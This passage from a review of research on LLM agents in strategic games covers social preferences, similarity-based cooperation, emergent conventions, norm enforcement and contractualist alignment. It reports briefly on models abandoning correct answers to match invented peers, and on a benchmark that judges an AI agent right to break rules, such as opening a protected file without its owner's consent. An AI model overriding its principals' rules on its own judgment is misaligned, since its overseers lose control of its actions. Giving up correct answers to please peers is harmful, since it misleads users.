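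The weights are also hard to estimate, because each round provides only one quantity for inferring both $\theta$ and $\gamma$. When the experimenters made one agent overproduce at 5.625, the other responded with 5. Yao and colleagues infer that $\theta$ fell to 0 and $\gamma$ rose to 1, but any pair with $\gamma = 1 + 9\theta$ fits equally well. In the next round, the first agent cut its output to 2.5 and the other returned to 3.75. They report $\theta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$ for that round, but with those values their formula predicts an output of 5.

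### Do models have such preferences without being told to?

A weight on others' payoffs explains more if researchers can estimate it from many choices and use it to predict new ones. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) did this for Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. The models played a public goods game, a game of collective risk and a game about a shared resource, each in 500 versions with different payoffs and lengths. The partner was a program, and the prompt described its rule, so the model did not have to guess the partner's moves. The statistical method also allowed for random errors, short-sightedness and a habit of repeating the last move, so that these would not be mistaken for preferences.

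One estimated parameter is the share of weight the agent puts on its partner's payoff rather than its own. A share of 0 means the agent cares only about its own money, and one half means it values both payoffs equally. An agent needs a share of at least one third to cooperate in our prisoner's dilemma.

Without any instruction about what to value, all three models had shares close to zero in every game, and their weight on inequality was also close to zero. But when Abels and colleagues gave the same models one-off choices from 15 tests of preferences, ten established and five designed for the study, the estimated share was about one half. Predictions based on these tests would have greatly overstated the models' generosity in the games. In the final round, with no future to plan for, the models also earned more for themselves than predicted.

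The language models may have been less generous because the games presented the partner as a fixed rule, which gives little reason to think anyone benefits from the partner's earnings. Even so, the estimates generalize somewhat, since a model fitted to choices in one game also helped predict choices in the others.

The estimates depended heavily on instructions. The average share in the games was 0.05 when prompts described an agent as caring only about its own money, and 0.93 when they described it as caring only about its partner's. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) found that six older models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, also followed such instructions closely in 2,700 ultimatum games. They assigned each agent a greedy, fair or selfless character and let it bargain over $10 for up to five rounds.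 Greedy proposers opened with a strategy they labelled greedy in 896 of 899 games, and fair proposers opened with one they labelled fair in 848 of 900.

Proposers prompted to be greedy ended up with only 60 to 64 percent of the money on average, whereas Yadav and colleagues expected at least 70 percent. The researchers suspect that training models to be cooperative tempers the extreme roles. Bargaining could also explain the gap, because the final split depends partly on what the responder accepts. Since the prompts assigned the characters, the games do not measure what the models would prefer without an assigned role.

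A prompt can easily give a model social preferences. Abels and colleagues found almost no such preferences in the games when they did not prompt for them, so a model that cooperates does not necessarily care about its partner.

### Reasoning as one of many

An agent that cares only about itself might still cooperate if it thinks that similar players will reach the same decision. Douglas Hofstadter made this argument in 1983 and called it superrationality. He reasoned that two equally rational players who face the same problem will give the same answer. The only possible outcomes are therefore mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and each player prefers mutual cooperation.

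The argument is controversial because one player's choice does not cause the other's. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by its effects, so under it a player should defect even against an exact copy, because defecting earns one more point whatever the copy does. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what the player should expect if it takes that action. Cooperating is evidence that the copy cooperates too, so the player expects 2 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and cooperates. This is mostly a philosophical puzzle for people, who rarely meet anyone who decides exactly as they do. Language-model agents often meet copies of themselves, though random sampling means that even copies can give different answers.

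The economist John Roemer proposed a related idea, the Kantian equilibrium. Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026) sum it up in *Kant-Q* with the question "What is the strategy I would like all of us to play?" In a symmetric game, where every player has the same actions and faces the same payoffs, the answer is the action that gives each player the highest payoff if everyone takes it. In the prisoner's dilemma, that action is cooperation. Hofstadter's player cooperates because it predicts that the other will do the same, but a player can answer Roemer's question without that prediction.

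### An equilibrium for partly similar players

Most pairs of agents are neither copies nor strangers. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues define an equilibrium that covers the cases in between. Suppose both players use strategy $s$, and one considers switching to $s'$. It expects the other to make the same switch with probability $b$ and to stay with $s$ otherwise. The pair $(s, s)$ is a similarity equilibrium if no switch is profitable on this expectation:

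$$u(s, s) \;\ge\; (1-b)\,u(s', s) + b\,u(s', s') \quad \text{for every } s' .$$

When $b = 0$, the other player never follows, and the condition is the same as for an ordinary Nash equilibrium. When $b = 1$, the other player always follows, so players choose the best common strategy, as Roemer's players do.

In our prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 2 each. A player who switches to defection expects 3 points if the other stays and 1 if the other switches too, for an average of

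$$3(1-b) + 1 \cdot b = 3 - 2b .$$

Continuing to cooperate is at least as good as switching when $2 \ge 3 - 2b$, or $b \ge 1/2$. Switching only some of the time does not help, because in this game the gain is proportional to how often the player switches. For two defectors, a switch to cooperation earns $2b$ on average instead of 1, so mutual defection is an equilibrium only when $b \le 1/2$. When $b > 1/2$, mutual cooperation is therefore the only similarity equilibrium. This prediction is more specific than that of repeated games, in which cooperation and defection can both be equilibria at the same level of patience.

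The threshold depends on how much a cooperator loses and how much the other player gains. If a cooperator still loses 1 point, the threshold falls to one fifth when the other player gains 5 and to one tenth when the other player gains 10. In the three-player public goods game with a multiplier of 1.5, the threshold is again one half. The concept does not always yield a prediction. For example, the traveler's dilemma with numbers from 2 to 5 has no similarity equilibrium when $b$ is between 0.4 and 0.5.

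### Nine models learn how similar they are

Kundu and colleagues tested whether models behave like this. They told each model to maximise its own points in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and gave it a percentage for how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own. They varied the percentage from 0 to 100 in steps of 10 and collected ten answers at each percentage.

Six of the nine models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B) went from always defecting at 0 percent to always cooperating at 100 percent. They reached full cooperation between 60 and 80 percent, a little above the theoretical threshold. With more reasoning, Gemini switched more sharply and closer to 50 percent.

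The other three models did not follow the theory. GPT-4o chose more or less at random, cooperating slightly more as similarity rose. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every similarity level, even at 100 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time at 80 percent similarity, but its cooperation fell to zero as similarity rose further.

The written reasoning helps to explain these exceptions. GPT-5.4 mini argued that defection is the dominant action, that a similar player would notice this too, and that both would therefore defect. Claude sometimes argued the same way and sometimes calculated that cooperating would give it a higher payoff, because the other player would probably make the same choice. Both arguments rely on the premise that similar players will act alike, but in the first the model settles on defection before applying that premise, while in the second it uses the premise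 to compare the likely results of cooperating and defecting.

Models that cooperated mostly seem to have done so for their own benefit. Kundu and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, look for 17 kinds of justification in the models' written reasoning. Maximising the model's own payoff was an important justification at every level of similarity. Superrational arguments became more common as similarity rose, appearing in up to 96 percent of cases, while concern for total welfare was mostly absent. Written reasoning may not reveal what produced a choice, but the models' responses to changed payoffs also suggest self-interest. Multiplying every payoff by three or ten leaves the threshold at one half, and it made no real difference to the models' choices. When cooperation gave the other player more, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost fully once similarity reached 10 to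 30 percent, roughly as the lower thresholds predict.

The models also responded to changes that should not have mattered. Describing the other agent as 20 percent "different" conveys the same fact as calling it 80 percent "similar". With the "different" wording, Gemini behaved much as before, but Gemma cooperated only at 0 percent difference and Claude never cooperated. In the public goods game, only Gemini cooperated at high rates once similarity reached 60 percent. DeepSeek's and Gemma's cooperation rates never exceeded 42 percent, and Claude stopped cooperating altogether. The threshold in this game is still one half, because each contribution adds the same amount to a player's payoff and so only the expected number of contributors matters. Kundu and colleagues point out that at 50 percent similarity to each of two others, the chance that both follow is only 25 percent, but this does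 not change the threshold.

### Similarity to a coin toss

A similarity score is a reason to cooperate only if it is evidence about how the other player will choose. Kundu and colleagues therefore varied which test they told models the score came from. Of the ten tests, seven were existing benchmarks on subjects such as moral dilemmas, personality and expert knowledge. One was about the prisoner's dilemma itself, and the other two compared random outcomes, one using die rolls and the other coin tosses.

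The source of the score made little difference. Gemini and Claude cooperated in response to high scores even when the scores came from dice or coins. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated these random scores as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated at a score of 100 percent, DeepSeek about 25 percent of the time and Gemma about 67 percent. In the earlier experiment, Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when the prompt listed the similarity score as unavailable.

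These results weaken the claim that the models reasoned correctly from evidence, because a careful evidential reasoner would ignore matching coin tosses. The models may have learned to apply a certain calculation to problems about similar players, whether or not the number is relevant. People can make a comparable mistake, since they are more helpful to strangers who share their birthday.

In practice, a similarity score would have to come from the agents' behaviour. Kundu and colleagues ran five of the models through four benchmarks, calculated how often each pair agreed, and had the models play the game with these scores. Scores from moral dilemmas led to an average payoff of 1.73, where full cooperation pays 2 and full defection pays 1. Scores from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, led to 1.02 because the models' answers differed so much. When the models instead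 rated each other's similarity from their answers and explanations on this exam, the ratings were much higher and the average payoff rose to 1.62.

Relying on such ratings can lower a model's payoff. GPT-5.4 mini scored as highly similar to the other models on most benchmarks, but it defected regardless of the score it was shown, so a model that cooperates with it because of a high score earns nothing.

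### What if everyone did that?

Universalisation means asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way, and it can help agents that share a resource. GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, includes a simulated fishery in which five language-model agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents decide how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fish population collapses. Starting from a full lake, each agent can catch 10 tons a month indefinitely, or 120 tons a year, but if each catches 20 tons in the first month, no fish are left.

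Bharadwaj and colleagues report that universalisation prompts significantly improved the agents' results in GovSim. This does not show that the agents adopted a Kantian principle, because the prompts also give selfish agents a reason to fish less. Working out what happens if everyone overfishes shows how quickly the lake can collapse, and an agent that wants to keep fishing has reason to avoid that.

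Kant-Q, a learning program with no language model, applies the principle more directly. Ordinary Q-learning, the trial-and-error method from the pricing experiments, treats the other players as part of the environment. A Kant-Q agent instead estimates what it would earn if every player took the same action, and updates an estimate only after a round in which they all did. Bharadwaj and colleagues prove that, given enough such rounds in a symmetric game, these estimates converge to the correct values and every agent learns the best common policy.

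In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Kant-Q agents learned to always cooperate, while ordinary Q-learners learned to always defect. In a simplified version of the fishery, with either 5 or 200 agents, Kant-Q agents caught 120 tons each over the year, while ordinary Q-learners emptied the lake in the first month. The Kant-Q agents had to share a random seed during training to achieve this, so that they all tried the same action at once. When they explored independently, their actions rarely matched, and with five agents the lake lasted only 5.4 months on average.

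Kant-Q has no defence against a player that does not share its principle. If one player always defects, the others never see a round in which everyone cooperates, so they learn nothing about cooperation and may keep cooperating or defecting depending on their random starting estimates. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest testing whether the other agents are Kantian and playing a best response if they are not.

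### Do these accounts replace best response or extend it?

Adding others' payoffs to an agent's utility extends the model. The agent still best-responds, but in a game with different payoffs, and a Nash equilibrium of that game has its usual meaning. The extension is informative only if the analyst fixes the weights on others' payoffs in advance, as Abels and colleagues did when they used one game to predict choices in another. The weights that Yao and colleagues infer can change every round, so they describe past play but predict little.

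Similarity reasoning changes the model more deeply. In the prisoner's dilemma the best response is always defection, so an agent that cooperates because of a high similarity score gives up a point whatever the other player chooses. The agent still maximises a blend of its payoff if the other player keeps the same strategy and its payoff if the other player makes the same change as the agent. This blend is the right-hand side of the condition for a similarity equilibrium. Kundu and colleagues use this fact to prove that such an equilibrium always exists in symmetric games with two players and two actions.

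In our prisoner's dilemma, the two accounts are easy to confuse because a selfish agent with similarity $b$ cooperates once $b$ reaches one half, and an altruist who gives the other's payoff a weight of $\theta$ cooperates once $\theta$ does. An experimenter can tell them apart only by changing what the agent knows about its partner. The table shows what each kind of agent would do in a one-shot game.

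| Partner | Selfish best-responder | Altruist with $\theta$ above 1/2 | Selfish similarity reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described as 80% similar | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Described as 20% similar | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
| Program that always cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |

GPT-5.4 mini matches the predictions in the first column. The six models that switched from defection to cooperation as the score rose match those in the last column, except in their response to meaningless scores. None of the recent models behaved like the altruist, but all had instructions to maximise their own points. Abels and colleagues also found near-zero altruism with programmed partners, using prompts without such an instruction.

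Neither account explains the payments that Huynh and colleagues observed in the collective-risk game when there was no risk. Those payments helped nobody, so an altruist would not make them. A similarity reasoner would not make them either, because six copies end up with less if they all pay than if they all keep their money. An inequity-averse player surrounded by contributors would pay only if its guilt parameter were at least 1, meaning it would destroy a unit of its own money to reduce its lead by one unit. The closeness term in Yao and colleagues' utility function could produce such payments, because it rewards an agent for doing what the others do even when nobody gains. But that motive is conformity, which takes no account of the others' payoffs.

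## How can a norm be told apart from many separate best responses?

Conformity could explain the pointless payments in the collective-risk game, but a group can act alike without having a norm. Drought can lead every animal in a region to drink at the same pool, even if none of them cares where the others drink. Similarly, copies of a model may all defect in a one-shot dilemma because each has separately worked out that defecting gives a higher payoff. A norm also requires some link between one member's conduct and how the others act or react. Philosophers and AI researchers have described that link in different ways.

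### Following a norm because others do

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues in *The Grammar of Society* (2006) that people prefer to follow a norm if they expect enough others to follow it, and expect enough others to think that they should follow it too. Someone who would act the same way whatever others did or thought has a personal principle or a habit.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) draws on Bicchieri's point that a norm can turn a dilemma into a coordination game. If defecting on a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma used earlier breaches a norm that the cooperator has kept, the defector's payoff falls by $k$, which could represent guilt, lost standing or a fine.

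| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, $3-k$ |
| Defect | $3-k$, 0 | 1, 1 |

If $k$ is above 1, defecting on a cooperator earns less than the 2 from cooperating, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Mutual defection remains one, because nobody gains by cooperating with a defector. A player who expects cooperation with probability $q$ earns $2q$ by cooperating and $q(3-k) + (1-q)$ by defecting, so cooperating is at least as good when $q \ge 1/k$. At $k = 2$ the payoffs are those of the stag hunt.

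Inequity aversion changes the game in much the same way as a norm, so an experimenter can't tell them apart from choices in one game. Unlike inequity aversion, though, $k$ depends on what the group expects. An experimenter could keep the payoffs and the partner's likely move the same, and change only whether the partner thinks people ought to cooperate. That change should matter to a norm-follower but not to a player who only dislikes unequal outcomes.

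Economists often use a simpler formula that leaves out the condition about other people. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, give one from Fehr and Schurtenberger. A player with material payoff $x_i$ whose cooperation $c_i$ falls short of the norm $c^*$ has utility

$$u_i = x_i - \gamma_i (c^* - c_i)^2 ,$$

and a player who meets the norm just has $x_i$. In a dictator game with £10 and a norm of giving half, this player gives $5 - 1/(2\gamma)$ pounds, or nothing if $\gamma$ is 0.1 or less. At $\gamma = 0.25$ the gift is £3. The player is still a maximiser who treats a breach as one more cost.

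### Completing a pattern

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, explain behaviour without maximisation. Their theory is largely about people, whom they model as having something like a language model in the brain. A person facing a choice continues the sequence of remembered and observed events in a likely way, much as a language model continues a text. Leibo and colleagues call this predictive pattern completion. They define a convention as a pattern that people reproduce because of precedent, and they call behaviour normative when a widely shared convention of approval and disapproval encourages it. People can state some norms as rules, such as laws, but know others only by example, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation.

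Leibo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a cleaning robot that should throw away candy wrappers but keep stray phones. Safety researchers once expected it to be hard to write a reward function that captured such common sense. A language model already contains the information that a phone probably belongs to someone, and its user can simply tell it to behave as a human janitor would.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that steady cooperation ended when neutral labels replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect", which fits the theory of pattern completion. The theory is hard to refute, though, because a model that defects may be completing the pattern of a game theory textbook. To test it, a researcher would have to specify in advance which pattern a prompt should evoke. Leibo and colleagues also based their case on systems trained mainly to imitate human text, and developers have since used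 reinforcement learning much more, which does reward results.

### Three tests

Anagnou and Salge define a norm without referring to what happens inside an agent. They adapt a definition that Evan Westra and colleagues developed for animals, and count a regularity as a norm if members of the group maintain it and the group could have settled on a different one. To maintain a regularity, agents must be able to affect one another and must act as if something is at stake for them, and others must be able to reward or punish them by changing that stake. The definition leads to three tests.

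| Test | What the researcher does | Result that rules out a norm |
|---|---|---|
| Regularity | Measures whether behaviour becomes more alike | It does not |
| Maintenance | Removes the agents' means of rewarding or punishing one another | The behaviour continues, and this group never maintained it |
| Alternatives | Runs the group many times from similar starting points | Every run ends in the same behaviour |

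The maintenance test identifies separate best responses. Agents who have each learned the same best response to a fixed environment will keep acting alike after they lose the power to reward or punish, so Anagnou and Salge say they have no norm. Defection in one-shot games is a clear case because the agents never had that power.

The alternatives test rules out behaviour that competition forces on everyone. High-frequency traders race to react first to price changes. A new cable cut the round-trip time for signals between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13, and microwave links then cut it to 8.5. The firms push one another to go faster, but in every such market they move towards the highest speed that technology allows. Sharecropping contracts pass the test. In a survey of more than 300 Indian villages, almost everyone within a village divided the crop on the same terms, but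 similar villages used different terms.

A norm can still consist of best responses. Two players who use grim trigger sustain cooperation by threatening to punish defection, and they could have settled on mutual defection instead. They can therefore pass all three tests while each best-responds to the other. Anagnou and Salge compare norms to the collusive prices in experiments by Calvano and colleagues, which varied across 1,000 runs with identical settings. The tests rule out only best responses that do not depend on how other members react, so finding a norm among language models would not refute the best-response model.

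### Who supplies the stakes?

In most experiments on norms, the prompt states the payoffs and tells the model to earn them. Anagnou and Salge object that the results then follow largely from the payoffs. Such experiments may show that models can sustain a norm, but not which norms they would form without a stated goal. Experiments on people also specify payoffs, but researchers know far more about what people care about outside the laboratory. A company might tell a purchasing agent to "get a good deal" when training has also inclined the agent to help the supplier's agent, and nobody has quantified either aim.

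Anagnou and Salge use the term "emulated stakes" for concerns that a model acts on because of its training. They discuss an experiment from *Conformity in large language models* (2025) in which a model saw several invented participants give the same wrong answer to a factual question. The model often gave up an answer it had got right alone, although nothing in the prompt rewarded agreement. The invented participants couldn't react, so this behaviour is not a norm under the definition. Anagnou and Salge call it an emulated regularity, a pattern that people maintained among themselves and that the model copies. Fair-share contributions that continue when there is no risk might have a similar origin.

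A later experiment, *Large language models exhibit normative conformity* (2026), tested whether others' likely reactions affect how models vote. Models voted on questions without a correct answer after peers had argued for the other option. Five of the six models agreed with the peers more often when, for example, the ballot was named, the vote would count in a performance review, or the peers would remain colleagues. If models respond to imagined disapproval, real disapproval from other agents might maintain a norm among them.

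Anagnou and Salge propose running the same group with an explicit payoff and then with an instruction that leaves the goal open. They would also compare models before and after fine-tuning, the later training that shapes how a model responds to users. They would measure actions, since an agent may apologise for a breach and then repeat it. Their criticism applies less to tests of whether models best-respond, because those tests need a stated goal.

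### Agreeing on a name

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a naming game with populations of 24 agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three Llama models. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents picked one of ten letters. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent saw its last five interactions and was told to maximise its own points. The prompt did not mention a wider population.

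All four models reached a shared letter, three of them within 15 rounds. Populations of up to 200 agents also converged. Ordinary best responses are enough to produce a group-wide convention, so the agents did not need to aim for one. If an agent thinks its partner will choose a letter with probability $p$, choosing that letter earns $150p - 50$ on average, so the best choice is whichever letter the partner is most likely to pick. In a version with two letters, Llama 3.1 70B repeated a letter after 99.4 percent of first-round matches and switched after 97.3 percent of mismatches. Both are best responses if the next partner resembles the last.

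Anagnou and Salge count the result as a norm, though it only weakly passes their alternatives test because some letters won much more often than others. It also passes their maintenance test, but so would every convention in a coordination game, because removing the rewards and penalties would remove any reason to match. Bicchieri distinguishes norms from conventions and treats such patterns as conventions, which people follow because it suits them once others do, even if nobody thinks they ought to.

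Groups sometimes developed a preference for one letter even though their agents had none at the start. With the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents without any history chose M 50.8 percent of the time, which is statistically neutral. But an agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 84.8 percent of the time, while an agent with the same history but the letters swapped chose Q only 45.1 percent of the time. A payoff-maximiser would have no reason to treat the letters differently. Repeated interaction turned this asymmetry into a collective preference.

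In larger populations, that preference can decide the outcome. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that, above a critical size, the outcome is predictable from the start. According to Anagnou and Salge, the critical size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand simulated ones, depending on the model and the pair of words. They conclude that above this size the convention is no longer a norm, because repeated runs all end the same way. This is a problem for the definition, because members of a large population may treat one another just as members of a small one do, and the other word may still be stable if the population starts with it.

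Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly a population held to its convention by adding agents that always used the other letter. The share needed to convert everyone ranged from 2 to 67 percent, depending on the model and on which letter the population had started with. In human experiments it is about 25 percent. With two letters, a best-responder should keep the old one as long as most partners still use it. Conversion by 2 percent therefore means the agents gave up a successful letter too readily or were drawn to the new one.

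*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) raises two objections. The first is that the simulation code narrows an agent's options to the last successful word, which would make convergence trivial. However, Ashery and colleagues describe a prompt that offers the full set of letters every time. The second is that models may have read about such games in training. When Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models, most identified it as a coordination game and correctly answered that the best move after a match is to repeat it. Fewer predicted that the whole group would converge.

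Recognition could explain why agents repeat a successful letter, but not which letter a population settles on. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) makes the related point that collective preferences differ between models and arise from interaction. Whether agents learned to coordinate from books doesn't matter under a behavioural definition of a norm, but it matters more for anyone who wants to use these populations as evidence about how human conventions begin.

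### Giving to strangers

The donor game is a harder case than a convention because giving to a stranger leaves the donor with less, whereas an agent loses nothing by following a convention that others already follow. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had 12 agents start with 10 units each and play 12 rounds in changing pairs. In each pair, one agent could give up any amount, and the other received double that amount. No two agents met twice, so a recipient could never repay its donor. The donor saw what share of its resources the recipient had last given away, what the recipient of that gift had given before, and so on, up to three steps back.

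In this game, giving away a unit is profitable only if it leads the next donor to give at least half a unit more. Two strategies that Vallinder and Hughes print from their Claude 3.5 Sonnet populations show how that condition can come to be met. A first-generation agent planned to give the average of the last three percentages in the record. If a recipient had given one percentage point more, this agent would give a third of a point more, which doubles to two thirds, so the recipient would lose by the extra generosity if the two agents had equal resources. A tenth-generation agent put 76 percent of the weight on the recipient's own last gift, so an extra point brought back 1.52 points. If these strategies were typical, generosity had become a best response because of how other agents reacted to it.

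Vallinder and Hughes came close to running the full maintenance test when they cut the record from three steps to one. Cooperation then rose less among Claude agents, and the gains among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents disappeared. There is also evidence that alternative outcomes were possible, since cooperation took hold in only three of the five Claude runs. The average first-generation gift was 50 to 54 percent in those three runs and 44 and 47 percent in the other two. This suggests a tipping point, though five runs are too few to establish one. The way models rewrite strategies may also account for some of the rise in cooperation, which is why *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* includes a condition without selection in its experiment.

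In another version, donors could pay to take away twice as much from a recipient. Gemini agents did this in 14 percent of encounters and ended up poorer, while Claude agents did it in 0.06 percent and ended up somewhat richer. Because Claude agents punished so rarely, their gain came either from the threat of punishment or from the large variation between runs.

### Who bothers to punish?

Punishment can maintain a norm, but a player who cares only about points would rather leave the punishing to someone else. Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024), in *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, studied this problem with seven GPT-4 agents. Each agent either took a test worth about 50 points or cheated for about 30 more. After the scores revealed who had cheated, the agents talked, and any of them could give up 20 points to deduct 90 from another's score. Cheating lowers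 an agent's expected score once the chance of a punishment exceeds one third, but the punisher gains no points in return for the 20 lost.

The game comes from Robert Axelrod, who proposed sustaining the norm with a metanorm, a norm of punishing those who fail to punish. *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies* summarises his simulations. Without the metanorm, cheating fell at first, but willingness to punish then died out and the norm could collapse. When he added the metanorm, every simulated society ended with frequent punishment and little cheating.

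Horiguchi and colleagues report that metanorms emerged from conversation among their agents, but the cases they describe are nearly the opposite of Axelrod's. In two of ten groups prompted to be bold and vengeful, almost everyone cheated, and agents punished those who had punished cheating. In two others, cheats retaliated on behalf of fellow cheats. Punishment protected cheating in all four groups, which fits Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's argument that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour. The prompts also set how vengeful the agents were, and groups given little vengefulness rarely punished, so the experiment does not explain why an agent would choose to punish when doing so lowers its own payoff.

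Horiguchi and colleagues then replaced the numerical traits with short personality descriptions and let the higher-scoring descriptions spread for 40 generations. Cheats soon vanished in two of five trials but stayed common in another. These different outcomes suggest that the group could have settled on different norms, although the starting personalities also varied.

### Learning a norm that already exists

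An agent that joins an established group has to find out which announced rules people enforce. Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Modules*, used GPT-4 to build an agent for this task. In their simulated orchard, chieftains announced which of five fruits to pick, and programmed villagers criticised anyone who broke the village's real custom. Before acting, the agent predicted whether the villagers and each chieftain would criticise each option. An algorithm then gave more weight to chieftains whose rules matched the villagers' criticism.

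The agent almost stopped picking apples when the only chieftain called for them and five villagers ignored the call. A version without the extra module picked many apples despite the criticism. When the villagers obeyed one of several chieftains, the agent with the module made the approved choice at least 90 percent of the time. Sarkar and colleagues repeated each condition only three times.

The villagers' behaviour was programmed and the newcomer could not change it, so the experiment tests whether an agent can learn a norm, not whether agents can maintain one. It also shows that norm-following can come close to best response, because the module predicts a sanction, counts it against the action that would bring it, and chooses accordingly, as a selfish player would in Bicchieri's modified dilemma.

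### Norms as equilibria

Game theorists can reply that existing theory already covers this. A norm backed by sanctions is an equilibrium of a larger game that includes the sanctions. If people coordinate using a public signal, the norm is a correlated equilibrium, in which each player does best to follow the signal as long as the others do. In Battle of the Sexes, for example, two players could toss a coin before each round and both choose the option it indicates. Each earns 10 or 7 points if both follow the coin and nothing if only one does, so both follow it and average 8.5 points per round.

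Sarkar and colleagues base their design on this idea, following a theory of law by Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast. In that theory, an authority such as a chief or a court announces which actions deserve punishment, much as the coin picks an option. People punish those actions because everyone else does, and the prospect of punishment makes cooperation the best choice, so people can achieve cooperation by agreeing on what to punish.

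This account explains well why a norm lasts, but not how it begins. As in any open-ended game, many patterns of punishment are equilibria, and the theory does not explain why a group obeys one chieftain and ignores another. It also has to explain why anyone punishes others when doing so lowers their own payoff. Sarkar and colleagues leave the incentives to sanction for later work, and Horiguchi and colleagues supplied them in the prompt. An equilibrium account also covers only conduct that others' reactions make worthwhile. A model that conforms to invented participants is not responding to any sanction, so its behaviour has to come from training or from a preference that the payoffs omit.

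### What people expect from language models

If people follow norms conditionally, cooperation between people and language models will depend partly on what people expect of the models. Niszczota and Antoniou measured these expectations in representative samples totalling 2,658 people from Britain and the United States. They paid participants extra for correctly guessing how most others would rate the appropriateness of an action. This method measures shared opinion better than it measures private taste.

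The British participants rated the appropriateness of eleven ways to split £10 in a dictator game. They rated an even split as most appropriate whether a person made the decision or had delegated it to a language model. But they judged the model more harshly than the person for eight of the eleven splits, including the even one. The model's rating for the even split was 0.2 lower on a scale from −1 to 1. The gap was wider for selfish splits than for generous ones.

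The American participants rated how appropriate it was to reject offers in an ultimatum game. They found it just as appropriate for a model as for a person to reject a person's offer, which suggests that people accept models as enforcers of fairness. They also found it more appropriate to reject an offer from a model than the same offer from a person. This difference was clear only for offers of more than half the money, so it does not show that people hold models to a stricter standard on unfair offers. Some people may object to a machine deciding how to split the money at all.

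Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, looked at forecasts instead. They had 72 students play a guess-two-thirds-of-the-average game in groups of three. The average guess was 29 against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The share choosing 0, the equilibrium number, rose from 4 to 15 percent. Of the eleven students who chose 0 against the models, six cited the models' reasoning ability and four expected the models to cooperate by choosing 0 and sharing the prize.

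Part of the change may reflect practice, because the students played against people first. Without the session that began with the human version of this game, the difference in averages was smaller and no longer statistically significant. The students also predicted the models' choices incorrectly, since GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 both chose 50. This mistake did them no harm, because any number below 50 wins against two opponents who choose 50. A student who chose 0 was therefore best-responding to the models' actual play as well as to an incorrect forecast.

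### Acting on what everyone would agree to

Some researchers would rather choose the norms agents should follow than wait for norms to emerge. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that an AI agent should do what the people affected would agree to if they could bargain under ideal conditions. They score an arrangement $x$ by multiplying together each party's gain over not cooperating, $\Delta u_i(x)$. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player one point more than mutual defection, for a product of 1. Exploiting a cooperator gives the exploiter a gain of 2 and the cooperator a gain of −1, so the cooperator would never agree to it.

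Real bargaining is slow and costly, so Levine and colleagues want agents to use cheaper approximations when these are good enough. An agent might simulate the negotiation, ask what would happen if everyone acted the same way, or apply an existing rule. It should choose the method $m$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_i \Delta u_i(x_m) - C(m, x_m)\Big],$$

where $x_m$ is the arrangement the method leads to and $C$ is the cost of using it. The formula is only a sketch. With two parties, doubling the scale of both utilities multiplies the first term by four and leaves the cost unchanged, so the choice of method depends on an arbitrary unit.

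Levine and colleagues tested the idea on four models with 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file when its owner is out of reach. In half of the cases, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone involved. When prompted to follow rules, the models used little computation but often gave the wrong answer in those cases. When prompted to simulate a bargain, they were almost always right but used the most computation. When they first chose between the two methods, their accuracy and computation fell in between. Levine and colleagues had labelled the right answers by contractualist reasoning, so the test partly favoured simulated bargaining by design.

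Unlike best response and Bicchieri's conditional norms, the proposal gives an agent a reason to act that does not depend on sanctions or on what others do. It also carries a risk that they avoid. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, an agent that acts on the ideal agreement cooperates and earns nothing if the other player defects. Levine and colleagues would have the agent predict what others would accept, but a simulated agreement does not bind the other player.

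## Do agents keep rules and promises when breaking them pays?

In abstract games, the payoffs are usually the only reason the experimenter gives an agent for choosing one action over another. At work, an agent may also have obligations, such as a law that covers its purchases or a contract it has signed. If it keeps an obligation when it would earn more by breaking it, it is responding to something besides the stated payoffs.

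### A rule that nearly doubles the price

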